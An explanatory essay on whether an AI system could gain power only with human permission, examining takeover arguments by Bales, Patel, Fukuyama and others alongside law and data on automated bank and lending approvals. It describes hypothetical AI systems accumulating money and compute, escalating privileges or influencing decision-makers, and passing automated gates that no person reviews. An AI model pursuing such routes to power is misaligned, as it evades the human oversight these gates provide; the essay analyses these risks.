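# Automated approval decisions and the argument that AI needs human permission to gain power

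## The argument that AI gains power only with permission

People who worry about advanced AI often describe a takeover in which a system much smarter than any person uses its intelligence to gather money, computers and influence until nobody can stop it. One reply, the permission argument, is that even a system this intelligent can't gain power unless institutions run by people agree to it. Banks hold the money, employers hand out the jobs, marketplaces control the route to customers, and all of them can refuse. The dispute has become a practical one because banks, employers and online platforms now let software make many of the decisions that, according to the argument, people make.

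Suppose someone sets up an AI system to run an online shop. The shop needs a bank account, a way to take card payments, a seller's account on a marketplace and rented computers to run the AI system. Each of these comes from a gatekeeper, an institution that controls access to something others need. When a gatekeeper grants access, it gives the applicant permission to do something new, such as hold money or list goods. An approval decision is the gatekeeper's yes or no to one application.

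Most such decisions happen during onboarding, when an institution identifies, checks and accepts a new customer or user. At a bank, onboarding includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity and risk checks the law requires before an account opens and while the customer keeps it. Fraud screening is the search for signs that an application or payment is false, such as a stolen identity or one phone that has opened dozens of accounts. A screening system is the software a gatekeeper uses to score, accept or reject applications, whether or not it includes a language model.

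### Intelligence and power

In this debate, intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and power is the ability to get things done or to get other people to do them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get another person to do what that person would not otherwise have done. Bales takes the notion of power-over from the political scientist Robert Dahl.

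Bales's example of power-to is a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients, who are now healthy, without anyone having to lose anything. Power-over, by contrast, may disempower others, depending on the details. A basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions has power over the team, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players, since they consent and benefit. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other party loses by definition.

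He uses this to rebut a quick argument for takeover. Writers on AI risk often hold that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather power, since money and technology help with nearly everything. That claim is about power-to, so it doesn't imply that people will lose their own power. To reach that conclusion, one must also show that AI systems would go on to dominate people, or would gather or use resources in a way that leaves people worse off.

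A gate involves both kinds of power. The shop's bank account gives it power-to. Because the bank can close that account, it has power over the shop and can make the owner send documents, drop a supplier or stop selling a product. So it matters both who gets through the gate and who, or what, runs it.

### Patel, Fukuyama and an earlier version

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a May 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, opens with a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power. But if intelligence means something narrower, like skill with abstract concepts, then the people who have the most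 of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. Trump has power because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Patel contrasts him with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, even though Britain, which had many people like Trevithick, went on to build an empire. Intelligence seems to benefit a society more than the clever individuals in it.

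Patel compares people with other people, who differ from each other in ability far less than a superintelligent system would differ from all of them. Among people of similar ability, charm, ambition and luck will decide who gains power, but we can infer little from that about a mind well outside the human range.

Patel's own conclusion is also more modest and less reassuring than the permission argument. He doesn't deny that an AI system could seek power, or that it could have whatever skills a politician has. He says that developers are currently making systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that this kind of intelligence is only loosely related to power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways. Such a firm would get permission from many customers, lenders and suppliers, one at a time, and none of them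 would need to think they were approving anything important.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a similar argument from the study of development in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025). An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested in a presentation that artificial general intelligence could soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionized workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners don't want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed water mafias buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices and will use violence to protect the trade. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all of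 these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

Fukuyama is explaining why superintelligence may not deliver economic growth of 10 or 20 percent a year, and he doesn't discuss takeover. Politics is only one of his reasons, alongside limited natural resources and the slow trial and error of building physical things. His water example still gives the permission argument some support, since it shows a good plan stalling because people who can block it would rather not cooperate. But those people refuse because they would lose something by it, whereas the online shop's bank earns fees from its account and the marketplace takes a cut of its sales. Gatekeepers like these mostly want to say yes, and Fukuyama's example gives no reason to expect them to refuse.

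An earlier version of the idea appeared in the summer of 2023 in Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis. Elkus borrowed the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe the resistance people meet when they act on the world, and argued that its greatest source is other people. His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Despite his dictatorial power, Putin depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. He also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, which he offers as proof that people can confound machines. The example is equally good evidence that an applicant can learn to game an automated approval system.

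### The argument in four steps

None of these three writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from their material, it goes like this:

1. To gain power, an AI system needs resources that others hold, such as money, computing capacity, labor and access to markets.
2. Institutions hold those resources behind gates, and an outsider gets them only by being let in.
3. People decide at the gates, and they can refuse.
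4. So an AI system can gain power only if people approve it many times over.

The fourth step, that people would have many chances to refuse, follows from the other three. It leaves open whether people would take those chances, so an optimist also needs to claim that someone, at some point, would notice that something was wrong and say no.

The first premise has good support. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that an agent needs computing power to run, so cutting off that power ends it. Whoever controls the agent's resources therefore has leverage over what it does. This leverage works even if the agent fears nothing and doesn't care about its own existence, as long as it can recognize that it won't reach its goals without resources. Payment accounts are an obvious place to apply such leverage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate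 Humanity?*, likewise treat a system's effective power as depending on its cognitive ability, autonomy, resources, coordination with others and the authority people delegate to it, all within the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't quantify any of this.

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, does try some numbers. He scores an agent's intelligence (I), its knowledge (K) and its control (C) between 0 and 1, where control means the set of actions the agent can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. Its competence, or real-world impact, is then

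IKC + KC + C.

Control appears in every term, so if C is zero, the whole sum is zero, however intelligent the agent is. If I is zero, KC + C remains, so someone with a rulebook and the authority to sign can have a large effect without being clever. Luuk built the formula to fit his existing assumptions about how the three variables relate, so it states the idea neatly but doesn't prove it.

In Luuk's simulation, agents make progress by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent's intelligence is the probability β that it picks the best productive hypothesis available; otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, the agent's chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and it approaches that limit only when productive hypotheses are very rare. In a digital setting with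 quick tests, the smarter agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When Luuk added chokepoints, which are steps that require a slow authorization, the advantage fell to 2.8 times.

Waiting for approvals slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If one agent needs 90 days for a job and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast. If both have to wait an extra 30 days for approvals, the totals become 120 and 40 days, and the second is only three times as fast. But the chokepoints in this model only add delay. They don't permanently reject an agent, and an agent can't get past them by persuasion. If software handles each approval in a second, there is hardly any wait, and most of the protection that Luuk measured disappears.

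### Objections to the first two premises

Some people think that a capable enough AI system wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. One reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that power among humans goes to whoever can direct other people, because no one person has all the abilities a big project needs. The reader added that an AI system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Those copies would then do what a human leader needs followers to do. Bales similarly argues that sufficiently advanced systems would gain little from human labor because they could do the work better themselves.

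This seriously weakens the part of premise 1 about labor and trust. It weakens the part about physical things less, because the copies run on computers that somebody owns and use electricity that somebody sells. The forum reader partly concedes this, expecting such systems to take growing control of physical things if somebody builds them and gives them the chance. The disagreement is about how long AI systems would keep needing what only outsiders can supply. It could be a long time if humans keep control of chips and power stations, or a short time if people let AI systems own and run them.

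The objection to premise 2 is that a clever enough system could get past the gates without permission. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes much of human power as "keyholder" power. A rich man is powerful because he has arranged for bank accounts and companies to respond to his passwords, fingerprints and identity documents. The post describes intelligence instead as the ability to escalate privilege, a computer security term for gaining access rights that a system's owner never meant to give, as a hacker does. Sienicki and Sienicki add a less visible route, in which a system influences the person who holds the right to decide.

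The post's author still thinks that a sufficiently smart superintelligence probably could make a sudden jump in power, for example by inventing nanotechnology, but doubts that any individual has done anything so drastic and rapid since people began to allocate resources by privilege. Such jumps may even get harder as people require permission for more things. The author also suggests that political leaders, who know better than most how much permission matters, may for that reason underrate what a vastly smarter system could do.

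Bales gives another reason to doubt that AI systems would rush to take power by force. Force invites retaliation, and people might try to shut the system down, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. Trade could be a safer way to get what people have, as it often is between countries. A system that reasoned like this would open accounts, sign contracts and pay wages, applying for approval where it needed to.

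### The premise that automation puts in doubt

Automation threatens the remaining premise, premise 3, that people decide at the gates and can refuse. If a screening system approves an application and no person looks at it, the applicant has passed a gate without a human decision. The fourth step would then fail even if premises 1 and 2 were true, because an AI system would need many approvals but they would not have to come from people.

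Among the claims that would put AI systems in a good position to gain power, Bales lists that humans will voluntarily give them a great deal of it. A bank that installs a screening system to save on staff is handing over a small amount. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the political role of AI, goes further and holds that anything able to structure people's choices, distribute resources and withhold information is already wielding power. By that standard, a screening system that decides who gets an account has some power over applicants even before any ambitious AI system applies for one.

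A defender of the permission argument can reply that people at the bank chose the software, set the score an applicant must reach, and can change the score or switch the software off. On this view, people still decide, only earlier and for many cases at once. This is a reasonable position, and many institutions already work this way. But it changes premise 3, which originally claimed that a person at each gate could look at the applicant and refuse. Under the revised premise, the person deciding wrote a rule some time ago, perhaps before AI applicants were common, and may never learn which of them the rule let in.

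## Whether a machine can give permission

Whether an old rule can approve an application in place of a person depends on what a permission is. A permission is an act by an authorised body that changes what the applicant may do, as distinct from what the applicant is able to do. A hacker inside a bank's computers can move money without having permission to. When the bank opens an account for a customer, the customer gains a right to use it, which the bank must honour until it properly closes the account.

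Permission normally comes with binding effect, authority and a person's judgement. An approval has binding effect if the institution can't simply act as if it had never given it, and authority if whoever gave it had the power to commit the institution. It involves judgement if a person considered the application and concluded that the answer should be yes. A loan officer who reads a file and signs the agreement supplies all three, so people rarely need to distinguish them. Software can give an approval that has binding effect and authority even though no person has judged the application.

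### Approval decisions and standing rules

An approval decision settles one application. A standing rule is a policy or threshold that someone sets in advance to settle many applications without a fresh judgement on each. Suppose a bank manager decides to open an account for anyone with valid identity documents and a risk score below 30. If 50,000 people apply the next year, the bank will make 50,000 approval decisions, but the manager may have made a judgement only once, when she picked the number 30.

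People can apply standing rules without computers. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), an article on Canadian public law, gives tax formulas as an example of algorithms that existed before automation. A clerk who works out a tax bill from a formula exercises no more judgement than a computer would.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), which advises Australian government agencies on drafting laws, warns that automation becomes riskier the more a decision calls for human thought. Its examples include whether to grant a licence and whether someone is a "fit and proper person", both typical gatekeeping decisions. An agency that wants to automate them anyway may have to write down the circumstances in which its usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied. Parliamentary committees then check whether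 the software would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials ought to decide on their individual merits.

A bad standing rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions before anyone corrects it. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts calculated from their averaged income, even though many had varying incomes. The government sent more than a million initial letters between July 2016 and April 2019, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement worth at least 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Robodebt demanded money rather than granting access, but a bank's overly lenient approval rule would multiply mistakes in the same way.

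### The tax letter in Pintarich

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether there can be a decision without any judgement behind it. Joseph Pintarich had filed his tax returns late and owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, took on the request and discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Celantano's note of the call recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

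Celantano keyed information into a computer template, which produced a letter that he didn't read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a payout figure that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed the rest of the interest. Celantano testified that he had never decided to cancel that interest. He had believed he lacked the power to, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to cancelling $75,000, although legally he could have cancelled the whole amount.

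Pintarich argued that the tax office had used up its power over this interest by sending the letter, so it couldn't decide again and give him less. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay but not about the interest, so there was no decision on the interest for the letter to express. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters, but they thought such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often".

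The third judge, Kerr, thought that the tax office had made a decision. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling this request, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed version without noticing a mistake in it because he hasn't checked it. He thought officials shouldn't be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what they had privately intended. He also thought it artificial to treat half of the letter as a real decision about payment and the other half as nothing, and he pointed out that Pintarich's bank had relied on the letter when it lent him money.

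Kerr still thought authority mattered. He wrote that people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. But he didn't think a decision required judgement on the individual case, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk and the legal idea of a decision had to adapt.

*Pintarich* is a slightly awkward test of automated permission. The tax office hadn't set up its template to decide who should pay interest, and the letter went wrong because a person used the template carelessly. An institution that deliberately lets software decide has a weaker excuse for disowning the result. The majority also accepted that their account of what counts as a decision might not fit every legal issue. The court never ruled on whether the letter could bind the tax office in another way, such as by contract, because Pintarich had raised that argument too late.

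### How later writers and judges received it

Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and doubted that such cases would stay rare. She cited a journalist's list of 29 legal provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers make decisions. In her 2021 article, Huggins argued that if courts can review only decisions with a human mind behind them, agencies have a "perverse incentive" to automate fully and so escape review. The phrase comes from *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (2020), by Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues. Ng and O'Sullivan had already called for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision" in *Deliberation and automation* (2019).

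Parliament can also settle the matter by statute. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance, a government computer may make an administrative decision only if a law expressly authorises it. Such a law normally treats the computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder, such as a minister or the head of the agency, and lets a person substitute a better decision if the computer gets it wrong. A minister can therefore be the legal decision-maker even if she has never heard of the applicant. The law makes the decision authorised and binding, but it doesn't mean that anyone exercised judgement in making it.

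In February 2026, the Federal Court of Australia returned to the subject in eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten. An officer of Australia's online safety regulator had concluded that a post on X criticising a schoolteacher probably fell short of the legal threshold for removal. She had no authority to order its removal, but she sent a request through X's portal for legal demands, citing the Online Safety Act, and X blocked the post in Australia within 75 minutes. When Celine Baumgarten, who had written the post, sought a review, the regulator replied that it had only made an informal request. The court held that the officer's intention didn't settle the question, and that a tribunal could look at what her message objectively conveyed.

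Boughey's *The Government is not the same as us* (2026) suggests that after this case a government may not be able to avoid review by arguing that an automated output had no human mental process behind it. Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent*, a law firm's note for government clients, advises treating Pintarich with caution. Both may be right about where the law is heading, but this case didn't go that far. The judges found that the officer did go through a mental process, even if she misjudged what she was doing, and two of them expressly declined to discuss decisions that involve no human thought.

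Baumgarten also shows that an official act can have a large practical effect without authority. X took down the post because the request looked like an order. Similarly, an approval that nobody had the power to give may still open an account, which will work until someone notices.

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions yet. A private member's bill, Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, would create one. The government is unlikely to support it because it is working on its own version, according to a news article on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

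### Machines that bind their owners

Private companies don't need a statute to let a machine act for them, and courts have long held them to the results. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking, an English case from 1971, a machine at an automatic car park in London issued a ticket to Francis Thornton, who took it and parked. When he returned for his car, he was seriously injured in an accident for which the company was partly responsible. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside the car park, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries.

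The Court of Appeal wouldn't let the company rely on that condition. Lord Denning reasoned that the company had made its offer by keeping the machine ready for customers, and that Thornton had accepted by driving in. The contract existed before he could read the ticket, so new conditions came too late. Denning also remarked that a customer can't bargain with a ticket machine. The other two judges relied mainly on the company's failure to draw enough attention to such an unusual condition. Nobody at the company had considered whether to let Thornton in, but the company still had a contract with him because it had put the machine there to deal with customers.

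In Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, software made the trades on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. When the exchange had too few orders to calculate a sensible price, the program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017, a technical failure at Quoine left the exchange with very few orders. Quoine's software registered some customers as having too little collateral for their loans and automatically bought ether from B2C2 to close their positions, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them.

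The court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake that B2C2 shouldn't profit from. No person had known about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They found that when he chose the fallback price, he hadn't believed that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay it. Lord Mance dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that Quoine should have been free to reverse the trades.

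The majority's approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input, since its programmer can in principle work out what it will do. The approach would be harder to apply to a screening system that runs on a language model, because the system's developers often can't predict how it will respond to a particular application.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law treats the absence of human judgement as a reason to protect people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the institution must at least let the person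 ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Separate EU anti-money-laundering rules will require human intervention when a bank decides whether to accept a customer.

A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an outside company's computer assess the applicant and then giving the final answer itself. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that lenders made the decisions while it merely supplied information.

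The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that had referred the case said a low enough score almost always led to a refusal. The EU judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's answer counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling puts legal duties on the company that produces the score, and vendors of screening software elsewhere face similar arguments about their liability.

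This is almost the reverse of Pintarich, where the Australian taxpayer had no decision to rely on because no human had reached a conclusion. In the EU, the lack of a human conclusion makes Article 22 apply. The EU judges also looked beyond the formal yes or no to what determined the outcome. A gatekeeper that buys its scores from another company may therefore be leaving much of the approval to that company, even when one of its own employees gives the final answer.

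However, Article 22 does less to catch bad approvals than bad refusals. Someone who is refused has a reason to ask for human review, but someone who is approved will usually just take the account. The right also belongs only to humans, so a company run by an AI system can't invoke it, and nobody else has a reason to ask for a review of that company's successful application.

### Whose permission it is

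A defender of automated gates can say that permission issued by software still comes from the institution, because the institution authorised the software. Institutions have always acted through employees, forms and procedures. A bank that installs a screening system chooses the threshold, earns the fees and takes the losses, so it would be strange to let the bank treat an approval as somebody else's act. Thornton and Quoine support this view, as do the statutes that treat a computer's output as a minister's decision. The view also protects people who rely on what an institution tells them. Pintarich and his bank had no way of knowing that Celantano hadn't read his own letter.

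A critic can reply that software without human judgement behind it is only executing a rule, and a rule takes into account only what its author chose to measure. Suppose the online shop run by an AI system applies to the bank with valid documents and a risk score of 12. The software opens an account, as the manager's rule requires. The manager might have refused if she had known that an AI ran the shop, but the application form had no question about this. Although she permitted a category of applicants, it is hard to argue that she permitted this one.

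The critic's view excludes too much to work as a definition of permission. Under it, the clerk who applies the tax formula would never make a decision either, and institutions could disown most of their routine approvals. The defender better explains who should answer for an approval after the software has given it.

But the permission argument is reassuring because a person reviewing an application might notice something odd about the applicant and refuse, and making software's approvals binding doesn't make that more likely. If anything, it makes matters worse, because an AI system whose application the software approves gets an account or a contract that the institution must honour, even though no person has thought about it. Quoine's technology officer noticed the absurd trades within a day, but by then it was too late to undo them lawfully. The tax office was allowed to take back its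 letter to Pintarich, but his bank had already lent him the money.

A judgement that someone made earlier can still matter. The judges in Quoine asked what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program, and one could ask the same about the manager who set the bank's threshold. If she thought about businesses run by AI systems and decided to accept them, a person did consider applicants of this kind, though not this particular shop. If she never thought about them, the shop still has a valid account with the bank's full authority, but nobody at the bank had a real chance to refuse.

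## How much of the approving is now automated

In the invented example, the online shop got its account through a rule that a manager had written without thinking about AI. It is hard to find out how many real applicants are approved the same way, because most surveys cover whether firms use AI rather than whether they automate approvals. A bank can truthfully report using AI if an employee has a chatbot summarise a file before she decides. It can also truthfully report not using AI even though a twenty-year-old scoring formula approves most of its credit cards.

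### Five ways to divide the work

Gatekeepers divide approval decisions between people and software in roughly five ways.

| Arrangement | Who says yes | Who says no |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | A person | A person |
| Software advises | A person who has seen a recommendation | A person who has seen a recommendation |
| Software rejects and people approve | A person | Software, or a person |
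| Software approves routine cases and refers exceptions | Software for routine cases, a person for exceptions | A person |
| Software decides all cases and people set policy | Software | Software |

Software that rejects applications has a very different effect from software that approves them, so the table doesn't show steps on a single scale. Suppose an employer's software discards 900 of 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads the other 100. Software has made 90 percent of the decisions, but a person has still looked at everyone who gets hired. If a bank's software opens 900 of 1,000 accounts and passes the other 100 applications to staff, software has again made 90 percent of the decisions, but nobody at the bank has looked at most of its new customers.

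The bank's arrangement therefore weakens the permission argument far more than the employer's does. When software only advises, a person still gives the approval, although that person may simply agree with the software.

### One bank account, step by step

Many institutions use several of these arrangements to process a single application. Suppose the shop's owner applies for a business account on her phone at eleven at night.

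The bank first checks her identity. She photographs her passport and her face, and software reads the document, looks for signs of tampering and compares the details with official registers. Backbase's *AI in banking* describes an AI agent (a program that carries out several steps of a task on its own) doing all this in seconds, "without a human reviewer in the loop for standard cases". Backbase sells this kind of software, so its description shows what banks can buy, not what they have installed. If the photograph is blurred or the details don't match, the application goes to an employee.

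The next step is sanctions screening, in which software compares the names of the owner and her company with lists of people and organisations the bank must not deal with. It usually also searches news reports and registers of politically exposed persons (officials and their associates, who carry a higher risk of corruption). If nothing matches, the application moves on without anyone seeing it. A possible match produces an alert, and an analyst traditionally works out whether the person on the list is the applicant. AI agents have started to do some of this work. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* lists sanctions and fraud investigations, from the first alert until the case closes, among their uses.

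In an ordinary case, no person is involved in producing the fraud score. Software calculates it from signs such as the age of the email address. People chose those signs, or chose the vendor that did, and someone at the bank set the limit.

In the acceptance step, the software opens the account if the first three steps raised no alarm. Otherwise, it refers the application to an employee, who can ask for more documents, approve it or refuse it. A more cautious bank could use the same software for the first three steps and still have an employee approve every customer. The EU's coming rules on human intervention push banks towards this.

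In the automated version, the shop gets an account because none of the checks flagged it, without anyone deciding that it should have one. Suppose each of the three checks refers 5 percent of applicants to staff, independently of the others. Then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of applicants become customers without an employee reading their file. The staff may be busy and careful, but they spend their time on the other 14 percent.

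Approving is also a small part of the work. CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026), a Vietnamese news article about a report McKinsey published in October 2026, puts approval at about 15 percent of the time banks spend handling KYC. Reviewing the customer takes about 30 percent, preparing and collecting data about 25 percent, and starting the file, assessing risk and writing the report about 15 percent each. These shares add up to 115 percent, so they are rough at best. Still, they suggest that a bank could automate most of its onboarding work and leave every approval with a person, so a bank that says AI has cut its onboarding time by more than half may not have automated any approvals.

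### What individual banks have done

JP Morgan has described one of the most ambitious plans. According to *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, the bank was building an onboarding system based on AI agents that would cut a process from up to five days to less than a minute. The article gave the launch date as "by the end of April", without a year. According to *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, a version of the same story in the sister publication WatersTechnology, agents would run the onboarding process itself instead of helping with separate steps of the existing one.

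It isn't clear whether the system planned for April went live. Pablo Garnica, who heads JP Morgan's private bank in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in a 2026 interview that it was using AI to onboard clients. The Business Times' *JPMorgan’s private bank using AI to make advisers more efficient* (2026), which carried the interview, doesn't connect this to the planned system or mention who approves the clients. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset* describes the bank's current AI as mainly a way to make employees more productive, and agents that work for hours with limited human intervention as the next phase.

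The one-minute figure is only a target. A compliance officer can't read a client's file in under a minute, so if JP Morgan meets the target for ordinary clients, and the minute includes the final approval, software will be approving routine cases.

ING's chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, says in Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI* that checks on a customer now take seconds, when they used to take anywhere from a day to many weeks. A full check involves about 100 questions. Van Stiphout thinks ING can probably answer 70 or 80 of them from public sources and data on how the customer banks, without asking the customer.

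He calls this more than enough for "a first conclusion", which suggests that another can follow, but he doesn't say who reaches it. He is clearer about how ING monitors payments after an account opens. Analytics help the bank close standard alerts faster, while risky ones stay open for people to investigate. ING also planned for mortgage customers to deal with a digital agent from 2026. The agent would collect their data and run the credit checks, though van Stiphout doesn't say that it would grant the loan. Standard Chartered described its own plans to use agents in KYC in the same Risk.net article as JP Morgan and ING.

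At private banks, which serve wealthy clients, approval is slower and people do more of the work. In July 2026 the Singaporean bank OCBC announced HELIOS, a system that searches for information about prospective clients in several languages and points out gaps for staff to fill. The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* reports that the median time to open a private banking account is now 15 business days, down from more than 30. Straightforward cases could take as little as a day.

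HELIOS works alongside relationship managers and compliance staff, so it counts as advisory software. Its use was also still limited. Over five months, more than 100 managers had begun to use it, and they had taken on about 50 clients through it.

Other products also leave the approval to a person. Incore Bank in Switzerland worked with the technology company Kyndryl to test agents built on Google's Gemini models. The Paypers describes the trial as a proof of concept in which the decisions stayed subject to human oversight. The 99 percent accuracy in the title of PYMNTS's *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* therefore concerns the work that agents do before a human decides. A proof of concept also can't show how the agents would perform with a bank's normal flow of customers.

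In a press release, Narmi, which sells software to small American banks and credit unions, announced a tool that reviews account applications and recommends a decision to staff (Narmi, 2026). The tool bases its recommendations on each institution's record of approved, flagged and declined applications, so it may also learn the institution's past mistakes.

Narmi says early users approve up to 6 percent more applications. That is the best case, and the company doesn't say how many early users there were or whether the extra customers turned out to be honest. But it is telling that Narmi advertises the increase, because small banks want more customers and a vendor can win their business by offering to help them approve more applicants.

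### Surveys of financial firms

Some of the best evidence on how much authority firms give to AI comes from a UK survey that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), found that 86 percent of the 196 firms that responded used AI.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the more detailed findings come mostly from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so they describe those firms, not the whole sector. Among them, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy, which is about two firms if that is a share of the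 105. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments.

This is good evidence for the view that people still control approvals, because firms have adopted agents very quickly but have been reluctant to let them approve anything important. However, the figures cover only agents, and banks were automating approvals long before agents existed. A lender whose scoring formula approves loans overnight can truthfully report that it has no agent approving loans and no plans for one. The figures therefore don't show that people make the approvals at the other 90 percent of firms.

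The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered automated decisions more generally. Firms reported that 55 percent of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The 2 percent from 2026 is a share of firms, not use cases, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed.

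Both figures are shares of use cases, not of decisions. A system that answers every credit card application counts as one use case, as does one that three people use to draft memos. So two percent of a bank's systems could, in principle, make most of its decisions about customers.

Upstart, an American company whose online marketplace arranges loans from banks and credit unions, reports figures on approvals specifically. It told investors in 2025 that more than 90 percent of the loans made through its marketplace were fully automated, meaning that they needed no human involvement on Upstart's side. For a personal loan, this covers the whole process from the borrower's first request for a rate until the money is paid out.

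Upstart's business is automated lending, so its figure is weak evidence about ordinary banks. The figure also leaves out everyone who applied and didn't get a loan, so it doesn't show how many applications went to an employee or who refused the unsuccessful ones. The lenders on the marketplace still decide what kinds of loan they are willing to make. Upstart does show that software can give, and has been giving, almost all the approvals in a regulated lending business.

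The international surveys are broader but give less detail about who decides. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, covers 352 financial firms that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 57 percent of them used AI for fraud detection, 54 percent for credit risk and underwriting, and 52 percent for KYC and preventing money laundering. These figures include pilots, so a bank testing a tool on last year's files would count. CCAF acknowledges that the firms volunteered, reported on their own use, and may have been keener on AI than those that didn't respond.

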